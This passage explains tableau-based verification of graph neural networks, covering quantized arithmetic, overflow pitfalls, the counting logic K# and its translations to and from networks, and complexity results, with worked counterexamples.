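Sälzer and colleagues let the procedure succeed when no rule applies and no clash has occurred. Read literally, this would accept a branch containing $(w\ \mathrm{ReLU}(\xi) = -1)$, because the α rule offers no possible choice for that term. An implementation must close the branch whenever a rule matches a term but offers no possible choice. It must also close the branch when the agg rule matches a term at a vertex with no successors and $k \neq 0$, because the sum there is 0.

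All aggregations at $w$ share the successors $w1, \dots, w\delta'$, whereas a tableau for modal logic gives each diamond its own successor. If $w$ has two successors and must satisfy both $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) = 3$ and $\mathrm{agg}(x_2) = 0$, then $x_1$ must sum to 3 and $x_2$ to 0 over the same two vertices.

### The spam account

The bot-detection network has two outputs. The first, $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1/125)$, depends on $x_1$, the number of messages an account sends per minute. The second, $y_2 = \mathrm{agg}(x_1)/1000$, measures how many messages the account's friends send. We test the claim that $y_1 \ge 0.9$ whenever $x_1 \ge 100$ on graphs where each vertex has at most five successors.

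The numbers are 32-bit fixed-point numbers with four decimal places. The machine stores each number as a whole number 10,000 times as large, so it stores 0.9 as 9000 and 250 as 2,500,000. The formula for a counterexample is

$$x_1 \ge 100 \ \wedge\ \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{125}x_1) - y_1 = 0 \ \wedge\ \tfrac{1}{1000}\mathrm{agg}(x_1) - y_2 = 0 \ \wedge\ \neg(y_1 \ge 0.9).$$

After the "and" rule separates the four parts, the derivation by Sälzer and colleagues runs as follows. All terms except the last four are at the root.

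| Step | Term | Rule | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 \ge 100$ | ≥ | $x_1 = 100$ |
| 2 | $\neg(y_1 \ge 0.9)$ | ¬≥ | $y_1 = 0.8$ |
| 3 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{125}x_1) + (-1)y_1 = 0$ | + | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{125}x_1) = 0.8$ and $(-1)y_1 = -0.8$ |
| 4 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{125}x_1) = 0.8$ | α | $\tfrac{1}{125}x_1 = 0.8$ |
| 5 | $\tfrac{1}{125}x_1 = 0.8$ | × | $x_1 = 100$ |
| 6 | $(-1)y_1 = -0.8$ | × | $y_1 = 0.8$ |
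| 7 | $\tfrac{1}{1000}\mathrm{agg}(x_1) + (-1)y_2 = 0$ | + | $\tfrac{1}{1000}\mathrm{agg}(x_1) = 1$ and $(-1)y_2 = -1$ |
| 8 | $(-1)y_2 = -1$ | × | $y_2 = 1$ |
| 9 | $\tfrac{1}{1000}\mathrm{agg}(x_1) = 1$ | × | $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) = 1000$ |
| 10 | no arity yet | arity | $\mathrm{arity} = 4$ |
| 11 | $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) = 1000$ | agg | $x_1 = 250$ at each of the vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The two terms for $x_1$ at the root agree, and so do the two for $y_1$, so no clash occurs. With an arity of 0 at each successor, the branch is open and describes a graph whose root has the value 100 and four successors, each with the value 250. The network outputs $y_1 = 0.8$ on this graph, which refutes the claim. The successors affect only $y_2$, so choosing an arity of 0 and $y_2 = 0$ at the root would have given a counterexample with a single vertex.

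Other choices were possible in step 5. The machine stores 1/125 as 80, and if it rounds products down, all 125 values of $x_1$ from 100.0000 to 100.0124 give 0.8. Of these, 124 would have clashed with the choice in step 1.

The original claim, with the threshold 0.6, holds in exact arithmetic. To prove it, the tableau has to close every branch. About 2.1 billion values satisfy $x_1 \ge 100$ and about as many satisfy $y_1 < 0.6$, so trying every pair would take more than $10^{18}$ attempts. Even a program that fixes $x_1$ first and computes $y_1$ from it would have about 2.1 billion cases. Reluplex would need only one bound, since $x_1 \ge 100$ implies $x_1/125 \ge 0.8$. Sälzer and colleagues say that nobody could reasonably write out the full tableau proof by hand, so they work through the false claim instead.

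The exhaustive search accounts for hardware details that a proof over the real numbers would miss. To divide by 125, the machine multiplies the stored value of $x_1$ by 80 and then divides by 10,000. Suppose it keeps only 32 bits of the intermediate product and wraps around on overflow, so that numbers above the maximum continue from the minimum. For an account with 2700 messages, the product is $80 \times 27{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}160{,}000{,}000$, which exceeds the maximum of 2,147,483,647 and wraps around to a negative number. ReLU turns this into 0, and the network fails to flag the bot. The guarantee with threshold 0.6 is therefore false on this machine, but it would be true if the machine kept 64 bits of the product.

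### A two-layer network that fails on one vertex

Sälzer and colleagues also give a two-layer network whose claim about its output looks plausible on one graph and fails on a smaller one. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the sums of the two features over a vertex's successors. The first layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + a_1 - a_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 2a_1 - a_2 + 1).$$

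With $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the sums of $h_1$ and $h_2$ over the successors, the outputs are

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 2b_1 + 2b_2 - 2)\\
y_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 - 2b_1 - b_2 + 2)\\
y_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 + h_2 - 2b_1 + b_2 - 1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The claim is that $y_1 - y_2 - y_3 \ge 0$ at every vertex of every graph. We first try a graph in which $v$ has edges to $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $v_2$ has an edge back to $v$.

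| | $v$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features $x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Sums $a_1, a_2$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

The second-layer sums at $v$ are $b_1 = 0 + 1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 3 + 0 = 3$. The outputs are 5, 0 and 1. The claim holds at $v$ because $5 - 0 - 1 = 4$.

Now take a single vertex with features $(0, 0)$ and no edges. All sums over successors are 0, so the first layer gives $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$. The second layer gives

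$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1 - 2) = 0, \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2, \qquad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0,$$

and $0 - 2 - 0 = -2$, so the claim is false. A tableau that tries an arity of 0 first can find this counterexample without creating any successor.

### Why open branches and counterexamples correspond

The proof has the same two directions as the one for modal logic. If the formula is true at a vertex $v$ of some graph $G$, we again map each name $w$ in the tableau to a vertex $f(w)$ of $G$, starting with $f(\varepsilon) = v$, and copy every guess from $G$.

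- For $(w\ \xi_1 + \xi_2 = k)$, we choose the values that $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ have at $f(w)$. The same works for ≥, ¬≥, × and α.
- For the arity of $w$, we choose the number of successors of $f(w)$.
- For $(w\ \mathrm{agg}(\xi) = k)$, we list these successors as $u_1, \dots, u_{\delta'}$, match $wi$ to $u_i$, and choose $k_i$ as the value of $\xi$ at $u_i$.

Every term on this branch is true in $G$, and a clash would require a constant or feature to have two values at one vertex, so the branch stays open. If $G$ has a cycle, the tableau copies vertices. In the two-layer example, $v$ would appear as the root and again as the successor of $v_2$, so the three-vertex graph would become a tree with four vertices.

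For the other direction, we build a graph from the names on an open branch. Each name $w$ gets edges to $w1, \dots, w\delta'$, where $\delta'$ is the arity on the branch. The terms $(w\ x_i = k)$ determine the features, and a feature without such a term can have any value.

We then show by induction on the size of $\xi$ that whenever $(w\ \xi = k)$ is on the branch, $\xi$ has the value $k$ at $w$. For features this holds by construction, and for constants it holds because there was no constant clash. For $\mathrm{agg}(\xi) = k$, the agg rule has placed $\xi = k_i$ at each successor $wi$. By the induction hypothesis, each $k_i$ is the true value of $\xi$ at $wi$, and the machine sum of these values is $k$. The other rules work the same way, so the whole formula is true at the root.

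The search terminates for the same reason as for K, with nested aggregations in place of nested diamonds and boxes.

### Overflow and the order of addition

$\mathrm{agg}(\xi)$ is defined as a sum over a set of successors, and the set has no order. This doesn't matter if arithmetic wraps around on overflow, because the additions then give the same result in any order. With saturation or floating-point numbers, the order can change the result.

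| Arithmetic | Values at the successors | One order | Another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from −8 to 7, with saturation | 5, 4, −3 | $(5 + 4) - 3 = 7 - 3 = 4$ | $(5 - 3) + 4 = 6$ |
| 32-bit floating point | $2^{24}$, 1, 1 | $(2^{24} + 1) + 1 = 2^{24}$ | $(1 + 1) + 2^{24} = 2^{24} + 2$ |

The agg rule adds the values in the order of the successors' names, so a counterexample may depend on that order. Confirming the counterexample requires running the network with the same order.

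The result is more robust when the tableau closes, because the search has tried every sequence of values and so has covered every order in which a machine could add the successors one at a time. But graphics processors often add numbers in groups. If four successors have the values 7, 7, −7 and −7, again with saturation between −8 and 7, adding them one at a time gives −7, 0 or 6, depending on the order. Adding them in pairs can give $(7 + 7) + (-7 - 7) = 7 - 8 = -1$. The tableau could therefore verify a property that fails only for −1, even though the property fails on the processor. To prevent this, the agg rule would have to group the additions as the processor does.

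Overflow can also affect the input condition. Suppose we have proved that $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) \ge 1000$ implies $y_2 \ge 1$ in the spam example. An account with two friends who each send 150,000 messages should meet the condition. But the largest 32-bit number with four decimals is about 214,748, so with wraparound the machine's sum is about −129,497. The condition is false for this account, so the proof does not cover it.

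One can exclude such cases with two extra conditions on the successors:

$$\mathrm{agg}\big(\mathrm{truncReLU}(x_1 - 42000)\big) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{agg}\big(\mathrm{truncReLU}(-x_1)\big) = 0.$$

Together they require every successor's $x_1$ to lie between 0 and 42,000, so the sum for up to five successors is at most 210,000. Truncated ReLU, which can be written with ReLU, limits each summand to 1, so these two sums don't overflow either.

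Infinite values cause a different problem. The floating-point example in Sälzer and colleagues includes $+\infty$ and $-\infty$, and their translation defines each output $y$ by the equation $\xi - y = 0$. If $\xi$ overflows to $-\infty$, no $y$ satisfies this equation under the usual floating-point standard, where $-\infty - (-\infty)$ is "not a number". The formula then has no model for that input, even if an output of $-\infty$ violates the property. Using $\xi$ instead of $y$ in the output condition avoids the problem.

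### Large and unbounded arity

The agg rule writes down the values for all successors at once, which is practical only when the arity is small. If $\delta$ is a large number in binary notation, or infinite, a vertex may need exponentially many successors. Sälzer and colleagues replace the rule with three that keep a running total. The term $(w\ i\ \mathrm{agg}(\xi) = k\ A)$ means that the first $i$ successors of $w$ have contributed $A$ to this total.

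1. The first rule starts with $i = 0$ and $A = 0$.
2. While $i < \delta'$, the second rule guesses a value $k'$, adds $(w(i{+}1)\ \xi = k')$, and increases $i$ by 1 and $A$ by $k'$.
3. When $i = \delta'$, the third rule closes the branch if $A \ne k$.

For $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) = 1000$ with four successors that each have $x_1 = 250$, the running total goes through 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1000. The procedure finishes its work below each successor before creating the next, keeping only the running total. If $w$ has several aggregations, the procedure has to update all their totals together, because each successor contributes a value to every total.

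The arity still needs an upper limit, or the search could keep adding successors forever. Sälzer and colleagues derive a limit from the number of different combinations of values that a successor can give to the aggregated expressions. This number alone isn't enough to explain why more successors are never needed. For example, $\mathrm{agg}(1) = 4$ requires four successors, even though they all contribute the same value.

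We can use the running totals to bound the number of successors a vertex needs. With $m$ aggregations at a vertex and $n$ bits per number, there are at most $2^{nm}$ combinations of running totals. If the vertex has $2^{nm}$ successors or more, some combination must occur twice as we add the successors' values one by one. We can then delete the successors added between the two occurrences. The later additions start from the same totals as before, so the final sums do not change. Repeating this leaves at most $2^{nm} - 1$ successors. With 3-bit numbers from 0 to 7 that wrap around, $\mathrm{agg}(1) = 7$ needs seven successors, which reaches the bound of $2^3 - 1$.

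A limit of this size is exponential, but a counter for it needs only about $nm$ bits.

### Memory, and hardness at three bits

As for modal logic, a depth-first search keeps only one path of the tree in memory, and Savitch's theorem lets us make the search deterministic. Each vertex on the path needs its counter, its running totals and a value for each part of the formula. To stay within polynomial memory, a program should close a branch as soon as a shared expression gets two different values at one vertex. The printed rules check for such conflicts only in features and constants. With $\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \xi_i$, a run could guess two values for $\xi_{i}$, four for $\xi_{i-1}$ and so on, and exceed polynomial memory before reaching a clash. Closing these branches early doesn't rule out any graphs, because an expression can have only one value at each vertex.

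Satisfiability and the LVP are therefore in PSPACE, whether the arity is small, large or unbounded. This assumes that $n$ is written in unary, so the input is at least $n$ symbols long. The assumption is reasonable because a program has to store $n$-bit numbers anyway, but it matters when comparing results. In 2021, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized feed-forward networks is PSPACE-hard when the number of bits is written in binary, so that a short input can specify very wide numbers. Sälzer and colleagues presume that the problem is in NP when the number of bits is in unary.

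For GNNs, the problem is PSPACE-hard even with 3-bit numbers. The proof is a reduction from modal satisfiability where each vertex has at most two successors. This restricted problem is still PSPACE-hard because the formula TREE, used in the hardness proof for K, requires only two successors per vertex.

One can turn a modal formula into a truncated-ReLU GNN that outputs 1 where the formula is true and 0 elsewhere. The LVP instance has no input condition and the output condition $y_1 \le 0$, so it has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The weights are −1, 0 and 1, and the sum over at most two successors never exceeds 2, so three bits are enough for these numbers.

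If the arity is unbounded, the formula itself must forbid a third successor. To test for three successors, the network subtracts 2 from the sum and truncates the result, which requires the numbers from −2 to 3. Larger sums must saturate, because if 3-bit numbers wrapped around, a vertex with eight successors would have the same sum as a vertex with none.

The reduction relies on whole-number features, because truncated ReLU turns every whole number into 0 or 1. It leaves ½ unchanged, which causes trouble if $\mathbb{K}$ contains fractions. For instance, the formula

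$$(p \vee q) \wedge (\neg p \vee \neg q) \wedge (p \vee \neg q) \wedge (\neg p \vee q)$$

is unsatisfiable, but if $p$ and $q$ both have the value ½, the network computes each disjunction as 1 and outputs 1. The 3-bit whole numbers avoid this.

The hardness comes from the number of layers, which grows with the depth of the modal formula. With a fixed number of layers and $\delta$ in unary, the counterexample is small enough to serve as a certificate, so the LVP is in coNP. In chemistry, where a carbon atom has four neighbours, a counterexample tree for a three-layer network needs at most $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ vertices. If $\delta$ is in binary, this argument fails even for a single layer, because the root may have exponentially many successors.

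### Maximum, mean and weighted sums

Other aggregation functions need only a different condition in the agg rule. For a target value $k$ and successor values $k_1, \dots, k_{\delta'}$, Sälzer and colleagues give these:

| Aggregation | Condition on the choice |
|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max(k_1, \dots, k_{\delta'}) = k$ |
| Mean | $(k_1 + \dots + k_{\delta'}) / \delta' = k$ |
| Weighted sum | $w_1 k_1 + \dots + w_{\delta'} k_{\delta'} = k$ |

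They report a PSPACE procedure for each case. This bound cannot be improved in general for weighted sums, because setting all weights to 1 gives the ordinary sum.

The network's definition must specify the maximum and the mean for a vertex without successors, and the rules must match. Overflow in the sum also affects the mean. With saturation between −8 and 7, the values 1, 2 and 6 have the sum 7 instead of 9, so their mean after rounding down is 2 instead of 3. Since the machine divides by $\delta'$, the arity must be a number in $\mathbb{K}$, which limits how many successors a vertex can have.

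The rule for weighted sums assumes a fixed weight for each edge. Sälzer and colleagues mention graph attention networks as an application, but these networks usually compute each edge's weight from the features of its two vertices. A tableau for them would need further rules to determine the weights. Schwarzentruber's slides list GNNs with attention as future work.

### The Python prototype

Sälzer and colleagues implemented the tableau in Python for whole numbers from $-a$ to $a$, with saturation and at most two successors per vertex. Users write the formula as nested tuples, and the program applies the rules one at a time, branching when there are several choices.

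The test network has the outputs $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ and $y_2 = 2\,\mathrm{agg}(x_1)$. The claim is that $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) \ge 1$ implies $y_1 \ge 1$. The program returns a counterexample in which the root has $x_1 = -2$ and its two successors have the values −3 and 4. The successors sum to 1, so the condition holds, but $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-4) = 0$. A root with the value 0 and one successor with the value 1 would also refute the claim.

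The only published running times are in a chart for this one formula, with $a$ from 1 to 20, measured on a MacBook with an M3 Pro processor. The chart's time axis extends to 300 seconds. At $a = 20$ the set has only 41 numbers, fewer than the 64 that 6 bits can encode, while even the 8-bit numbers common in quantized networks have 256 values.

The search grows quickly because a single sum can be split in many ways. For $a = 20$, there are 41 ways to write 0 as a sum of two numbers in the set, and 231 ways to write 20, because every sum above 20 saturates at 20. In general, the largest number $a$ can be split in $(a+1)(a+2)/2$ ways, which is 8256 for signed 8-bit numbers, where $a = 127$.

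## Translating truncated-ReLU graph networks into a counting logic

The tableau for quantized networks has to guess a number for every quantity in the computation. A shorter method works for networks with truncated ReLU, integer weights and features that are 0 or 1. Each layer outputs only 0s and 1s, so summing a feature over a vertex's successors means counting the successors where that feature is 1. The whole network then becomes a formula about counts, and the counts can stay unknown until a solver has to find them.

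Numbers are exact and unbounded here, so nothing rounds or overflows, and a vertex can have any finite number of successors.

### Formulas that count successors

Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues introduced the logic K# for this purpose in *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024). Like the language for quantized networks, it has both formulas and numerical expressions:

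$$
\begin{aligned}
\varphi &::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \vee \varphi \mid \xi \ge 0\\
\xi &::= c \mid 1_\varphi \mid \#\varphi \mid \xi + \xi \mid c\,\xi
\end{aligned}
$$

The constants $c$ are integers. At a vertex $u$, the count $\#\varphi$ is the number of successors of $u$ where $\varphi$ is true. The indicator $1_\varphi$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true at $u$ itself, and 0 otherwise. "And", $=$, $\le$ and comparisons between two expressions are abbreviations.

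Both operators of modal logic are special cases, since $\Diamond\varphi$ means $\#\varphi \ge 1$ and $\Box\varphi$ means $\#\neg\varphi \le 0$. But K# can also compare and add counts. Nunn and colleagues use the example of a person who has a musician friend and at most a third of whose friends play the tuba:

$$\#\mathit{musician} \ge 1 \ \wedge\ \#\top \ge 3\,\#\mathit{tuba}$$

The formula $\top$ is always true, so $\#\top$ is the number of friends. The indicator lets a formula include the vertex itself in the total. For instance, $1_p + \#p \ge 3$ means that a person and their friends include at least three violinists. Counts can also be nested. For example, $\#(\#p \ge 2) \le 1$ means that at most one of the person's friends has two or more friends who are violinists.

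### What graded modal logic leaves out

Graded modal logic is an older extension of K. Its operator $\Diamond^{\ge k}\varphi$ means that at least $k$ successors satisfy $\varphi$, which is written $\#\varphi \ge k$ in K#. The threshold $k$ is a fixed number, so graded modal logic cannot compare one count with another.

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and other researchers proved that every formula of graded modal logic has an equivalent GNN with truncated ReLU and sums. As a partial converse, they proved that if a GNN accepts exactly the vertices described by a formula of first-order logic, which quantifies over vertices with "for all" and "there exists", then some formula of graded modal logic describes the same vertices.

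The converse does not cover every GNN. One layer can test whether a vertex has at least as many successors with $p$ as with $q$, or $\#p \ge \#q$, but no first-order formula can express this property. For every $r$, the property holds at a vertex that has $r$ successors with only $p$ and $r$ with only $q$, and fails at a vertex that has $r$ with only $p$ and $r+1$ with only $q$. A formula with $r$ nested quantifiers can single out at most $r$ successors at a time, so it cannot distinguish the two vertices.

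Nunn and colleagues point out that the proof of the 2020 converse is not constructive, so a verifier cannot use it to obtain the formula even where the converse applies. For K#, they give polynomial-time translations in both directions.

### From a formula to a network

For each subformula, the network computes a number that is 1 where the subformula is true and 0 where it is false. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers for $\varphi$ and $\psi$. The expression $\xi'$ is $\xi$ with each indicator $1_\varphi$ replaced by $a$ and each count $\#\varphi$ replaced by $\mathrm{agg}(a)$.

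| Formula | Number in the network |
|---|---|
| $p_i$ | $x_i$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\mathrm{truncReLU}(1 - a)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | $\mathrm{truncReLU}(a + b - 1)$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | $\mathrm{truncReLU}(a + b)$ |
| $\xi \ge 0$ | $\mathrm{truncReLU}(\xi' + 1)$ |

For a conjunction, $a + b - 1$ is 1 if both parts are true and at most 0 otherwise. The last row works because $\xi'$ is always an integer. If $\xi'$ is at least 0, then $\xi' + 1$ is at least 1, so the output is 1. If $\xi'$ is negative, it is at most $-1$, so the output is 0.

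To arrange these numbers in layers, Nunn and colleagues give the network one feature per subformula and apply the same update at every layer. A feature becomes correct one layer after the features for its parts, and then stays correct. They illustrate this with the formula $\neg(p \vee 3\,\#q \ge 8)$. After the features for $p$ and $q$, which never change, the updates are

$$x_3 := \mathrm{truncReLU}(3\,\mathrm{agg}(x_2) - 7), \quad x_4 := \mathrm{truncReLU}(x_1 + x_3), \quad x_5 := \mathrm{truncReLU}(1 - x_4).$$

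The formula is false at a vertex that has neither $p$ nor $q$ but has three successors with $q$, since $3 \times 3 \ge 8$.

| | $p$ | $q$ | $3\,\#q \ge 8$ | $p \vee 3\,\#q \ge 8$ | whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The paper describes this network as having two layers, but it needs three, because with two it would wrongly accept the vertex. For long formulas, the number of layers can far exceed the modal depth. A network with a number of layers proportional to the modal depth also exists, but Nunn and colleagues do not have a polynomial-time construction for it.

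### From a network to a formula

A verifier needs the opposite translation. Here $\xi'$ is the translation of $\xi$.

| Part of the network | Expression in K# |
|---|---|
| $x_i$ | $1_{p_i}$ |
| constants, sums and multiples | unchanged |
| $\mathrm{truncReLU}(\xi)$ | $1_{\xi' \ge 1}$ |
| $\mathrm{agg}(x_i)$ | $\#p_i$ |
| $\mathrm{agg}(\mathrm{truncReLU}(\xi))$ | $\#(\xi' \ge 1)$ |

Truncated ReLU maps an integer to 1 if it is at least 1 and to 0 otherwise, so it acts as an indicator. Aggregation becomes a count because each successor contributes 0 or 1 to the sum.

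The translation of an aggregation relies on every successor contributing 0 or 1. This holds for the GNNs considered here because they aggregate only input features and the outputs of earlier layers, all of which are 0 or 1. The translation would fail for other values. Suppose a vertex has two successors, each with three successors of its own. Then $\mathrm{agg}(\mathrm{agg}(1))$ is $3 + 3 = 6$, but $\#(\#\top \ge 1)$ is only 2, because each successor with a positive value is counted once, however large that value is.

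Let $\varphi_t$ and $\varphi'_t$ be the formulas for the two features after layer $t$. With truncated ReLU as the activation function, the first line of the two-feature layer from the previous section becomes

$$\varphi_{t+1} \;=\; \big(1_{\varphi_t} + 2 \cdot 1_{\varphi'_t} - 3\,\#\varphi_t + 4\,\#\varphi'_t + 5 \,\ge\, 1\big).$$

As before, storing shared subformulas only once keeps the formula small. If a solver requires the formula to be written out in full, one can name $\varphi_t$ with a new proposition $q$, require $q \leftrightarrow \varphi_t$ at every vertex that the original formula can reach, and replace all other occurrences of $\varphi_t$ with $q$. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and its length stays polynomial.

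### Encoding a one-layer network and a claim about it

Consider a network with two features and one layer that answers yes at a vertex when

$$\mathrm{truncReLU}\big(\mathrm{agg}(x_1) - \mathrm{agg}(x_2)\big) \ge 1.$$

Someone claims that two successors with $x_1$ are enough for the network to output yes. The translation replaces the two aggregations with $\#p_1$ and $\#p_2$ and the activation with an indicator, which gives $1_{\#p_1 - \#p_2 \ge 1} \ge 1$. An indicator is at least 1 exactly when its formula is true, so the network's formula simplifies to $\#p_1 - \#p_2 \ge 1$.

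A counterexample is a vertex that has two successors with $x_1$ but gets a no. The formula to test is therefore

$$\#p_1 \ge 2 \ \wedge\ \neg(\#p_1 - \#p_2 \ge 1).$$

Since counts are integers, a difference that is not at least 1 is at most 0. We can rewrite the formula without the negation as

$$\#p_1 \ge 2 \ \wedge\ \#p_2 - \#p_1 \ge 0.$$

The formula does not limit the number of successors or specify whether one successor may have both features. The tableau in the next section must determine which sets of successors can have the required sizes.

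With a second layer, the counts become nested. If $h$ is the output of the first layer and the network accepts when $\mathrm{truncReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(h) - 1) \ge 1$, its formula is $\#(\#p_1 - \#p_2 \ge 1) \ge 2$, which means that the one-layer network accepts at least two successors.

### Fractional weights

Trained weights are rarely integers. With fractional weights, a layer can output values between 0 and 1, so a simple count no longer gives the sum. Scaling the values to integers fixes this. If $M$ is a common denominator of all weights and biases, every value after layer $t$ is a multiple of $1/M^t$, so multiplying it by $M^t$ gives an integer from 0 to $M^t$.

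Suppose the first layer computes $h = \mathrm{truncReLU}(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{agg}(x_1))$. Here $M = 2$, and $h$ is 0, ½ or 1 depending on whether the vertex has no, one, or several successors with $x_1$. In K#,

$$2h = 1_{\#p_1 = 1} + 2 \cdot 1_{\#p_1 \ge 2}, \qquad 2\,\mathrm{agg}(h) = \#(\#p_1 = 1) + 2\,\#(\#p_1 \ge 2).$$

If the second layer computes $\mathrm{truncReLU}(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{agg}(h))$ and the network accepts when the result is 1, then $\mathrm{agg}(h)$ must be at least 2. The network's formula is $\#(\#p_1 = 1) + 2\,\#(\#p_1 \ge 2) \ge 4$.

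In general, let $E$ be the scaled input of an activation function at layer $t$ and $H$ its scaled output. Schwarzentruber gives the translations

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{M^t - 1} i \cdot 1_{E = i} + M^t \cdot 1_{E \ge M^t}, \qquad \mathrm{agg}(H) = \sum_{i=1}^{M^t} i \cdot \#(H = i).$$

With weights to two decimal places, $M$ can be 100, and each of these sums then has a million terms at the third layer. Even with $M = 2$, the number of terms doubles with every layer, so Schwarzentruber's remark that there is no exponential growth if $M$ is written in unary is true only for a fixed number of layers.

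Benedikt and colleagues independently found a logic with the same expressive power. Their translation covers every activation function that is constant below some threshold and above another. It relies on each layer having only finitely many possible output values across all graphs when the weights are rational. If the previous layer has finitely many values, all weighted sums of them are multiples of some fixed fraction, and only finitely many such multiples lie between the two thresholds. The argument fails for irrational weights. For example, $\mathrm{truncReLU}(\sqrt2\,\mathrm{agg}(x_1) - \mathrm{agg}(x_2))$ can take infinitely many values.

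Their logic has no indicator, and the translation writes a separate formula for each possible vector of values at a layer. For ten features that are 0 or 1, it can write 1024 formulas, while K# needs ten. Their results show that fractional weights do not let these networks accept any new sets of vertices. One can translate a network with fractional weights into the logic and then back into a truncated-ReLU network with integer weights, though the new network may be much larger.

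### Guessing a value to avoid the long sum

Schwarzentruber keeps the formula short by replacing each of the two sums with a new symbol that stores only $M^t$ and the expression inside the sum. The tableau has a special rule for each symbol.

At most one indicator in the sum for $H$ can be 1. The tableau therefore guesses the value $i$ of the whole sum, replaces the sum with $i$, and adds the constraint $E = i$ to the branch. For $i = 0$ the constraint is $E \le 0$, and for $i = M^t$ it is $E \ge M^t$. Even with a million possible values, the tableau has to store only one at a time, which takes 20 bits.

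An aggregation needs more care because different successors can have different values. The tableau for K# groups successors by which of the counted formulas they satisfy. Since $H$ has only one value at each successor, the formulas $H = 1$, $H = 2$ and so on exclude one another. The tableau can therefore label each group with its value of $H$, again in about 20 bits, instead of considering combinations of a million separate formulas. For example, a group of five successors labelled 3 contributes 15 to the sum.

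This resembles the guessing in the tableau for quantized networks. That tableau also guesses how each sum splits into parts, whereas here the sums remain linear constraints for an arithmetic solver. With this encoding, the search still needs only polynomial memory. Benedikt and colleagues also list satisfiability for truncated-ReLU networks with rational weights as PSPACE-complete.

### Robustness and explanation

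Once the network is expressed as a formula $N$, a verifier can answer many questions with the same satisfiability test. A network is robust on a region if its answer is the same for every input there, so the verifier can describe the region by a formula $\varphi$ and test whether $\varphi \wedge \neg N$ is satisfiable.

For example, take the one-layer network and a vertex with three successors that have only $x_1$. Does the answer stay yes if somebody adds up to two successors with arbitrary features? Every graph that can result satisfies

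$$\varphi \;=\; \#(p_1 \wedge \neg p_2) \ge 3 \ \wedge\ \#(\neg p_1 \wedge p_2) \le 2.$$

Successors with both features cancel in $\#p_1 - \#p_2$, so the difference is at least $3 - 2 = 1$. The formula $\varphi \wedge \neg N$ is therefore unsatisfiable, and the "yes" answer is robust. If someone may add three successors, the difference can fall to 0 and the answer can change.

An abductive explanation of a yes is a minimal condition that guarantees it. To check that $\varphi$ guarantees a yes, we again test $\varphi \wedge \neg N$. To check minimality, we drop each part of $\varphi$ in turn and repeat the test, which should now find a counterexample. For the one-layer network, $\#p_1 \ge 1 \wedge \#p_2 = 0$ guarantees a yes, and both parts are necessary. A vertex with no successors satisfies $\#p_2 = 0$ but gets a no. A vertex with one successor with $x_1$ and another with $x_2$ satisfies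 $\#p_1 \ge 1$, but the difference is 0, so it also gets a no.

As an example of explanation, Nunn and colleagues ask whether every person a network recommends has the tuba property above. If so, the property is necessary for a recommendation, but an explanation must also be sufficient. Testing whether $N$ and $\varphi$ ever disagree checks both conditions. Nunn and colleagues suggest using this test to check candidate explanations that other programs generate. The same test can compare two networks, such as the versions before and after retraining.

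Nunn and colleagues prove that checking sufficiency, necessity, equivalence or overlap between a network and a formula is PSPACE-complete when the weights are integers. Equivalence, for example, is hard because a network that accepts everything is equivalent to $\varphi$ exactly when $\varphi$ is true at every vertex of every graph.

K# can express only some conditions, because each of its formulas is equivalent to a GNN. For example, three people might all be friends with each other, while six others form a ring in which each is friends with their two neighbours. If all nine start with the same features, they look alike at every layer because each has two friends, so a GNN without a global readout gives them all the same answer. K# therefore cannot express "has two friends who know each other", which is true of everyone in the group of three and of nobody in the ring.

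## Deciding the counting logic and copying out the counterexample graph

Once a verifier has turned a truncated-ReLU network and a claim about it into a K# formula, it must check whether the formula has a model. The tableau for K comes close to doing this. Its Boolean rules work unchanged, and it already builds a tree of successors from the root down, but it cannot make the numbers of successors consistent with one another.

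### Why the counts depend on one another

The simplest extension of the tableau treats each count as an unknown number. It asks an arithmetic solver for suitable values and checks separately that each counted formula with a positive value is satisfiable. This goes wrong on the formula

$$\#p = 1 \ \wedge\ \#\neg p = 1 \ \wedge\ \#q = 1 \ \wedge\ \#\neg q = 0.$$

The solver returns the values 1, 1, 1 and 0. Since $p$, $\neg p$ and $q$ are each satisfiable, the extended tableau accepts, but no graph has such a vertex. Every successor satisfies exactly one of $p$ and $\neg p$, and exactly one of $q$ and $\neg q$, so the vertex would need both $1 + 1 = 2$ successors and $1 + 0 = 1$ successor.

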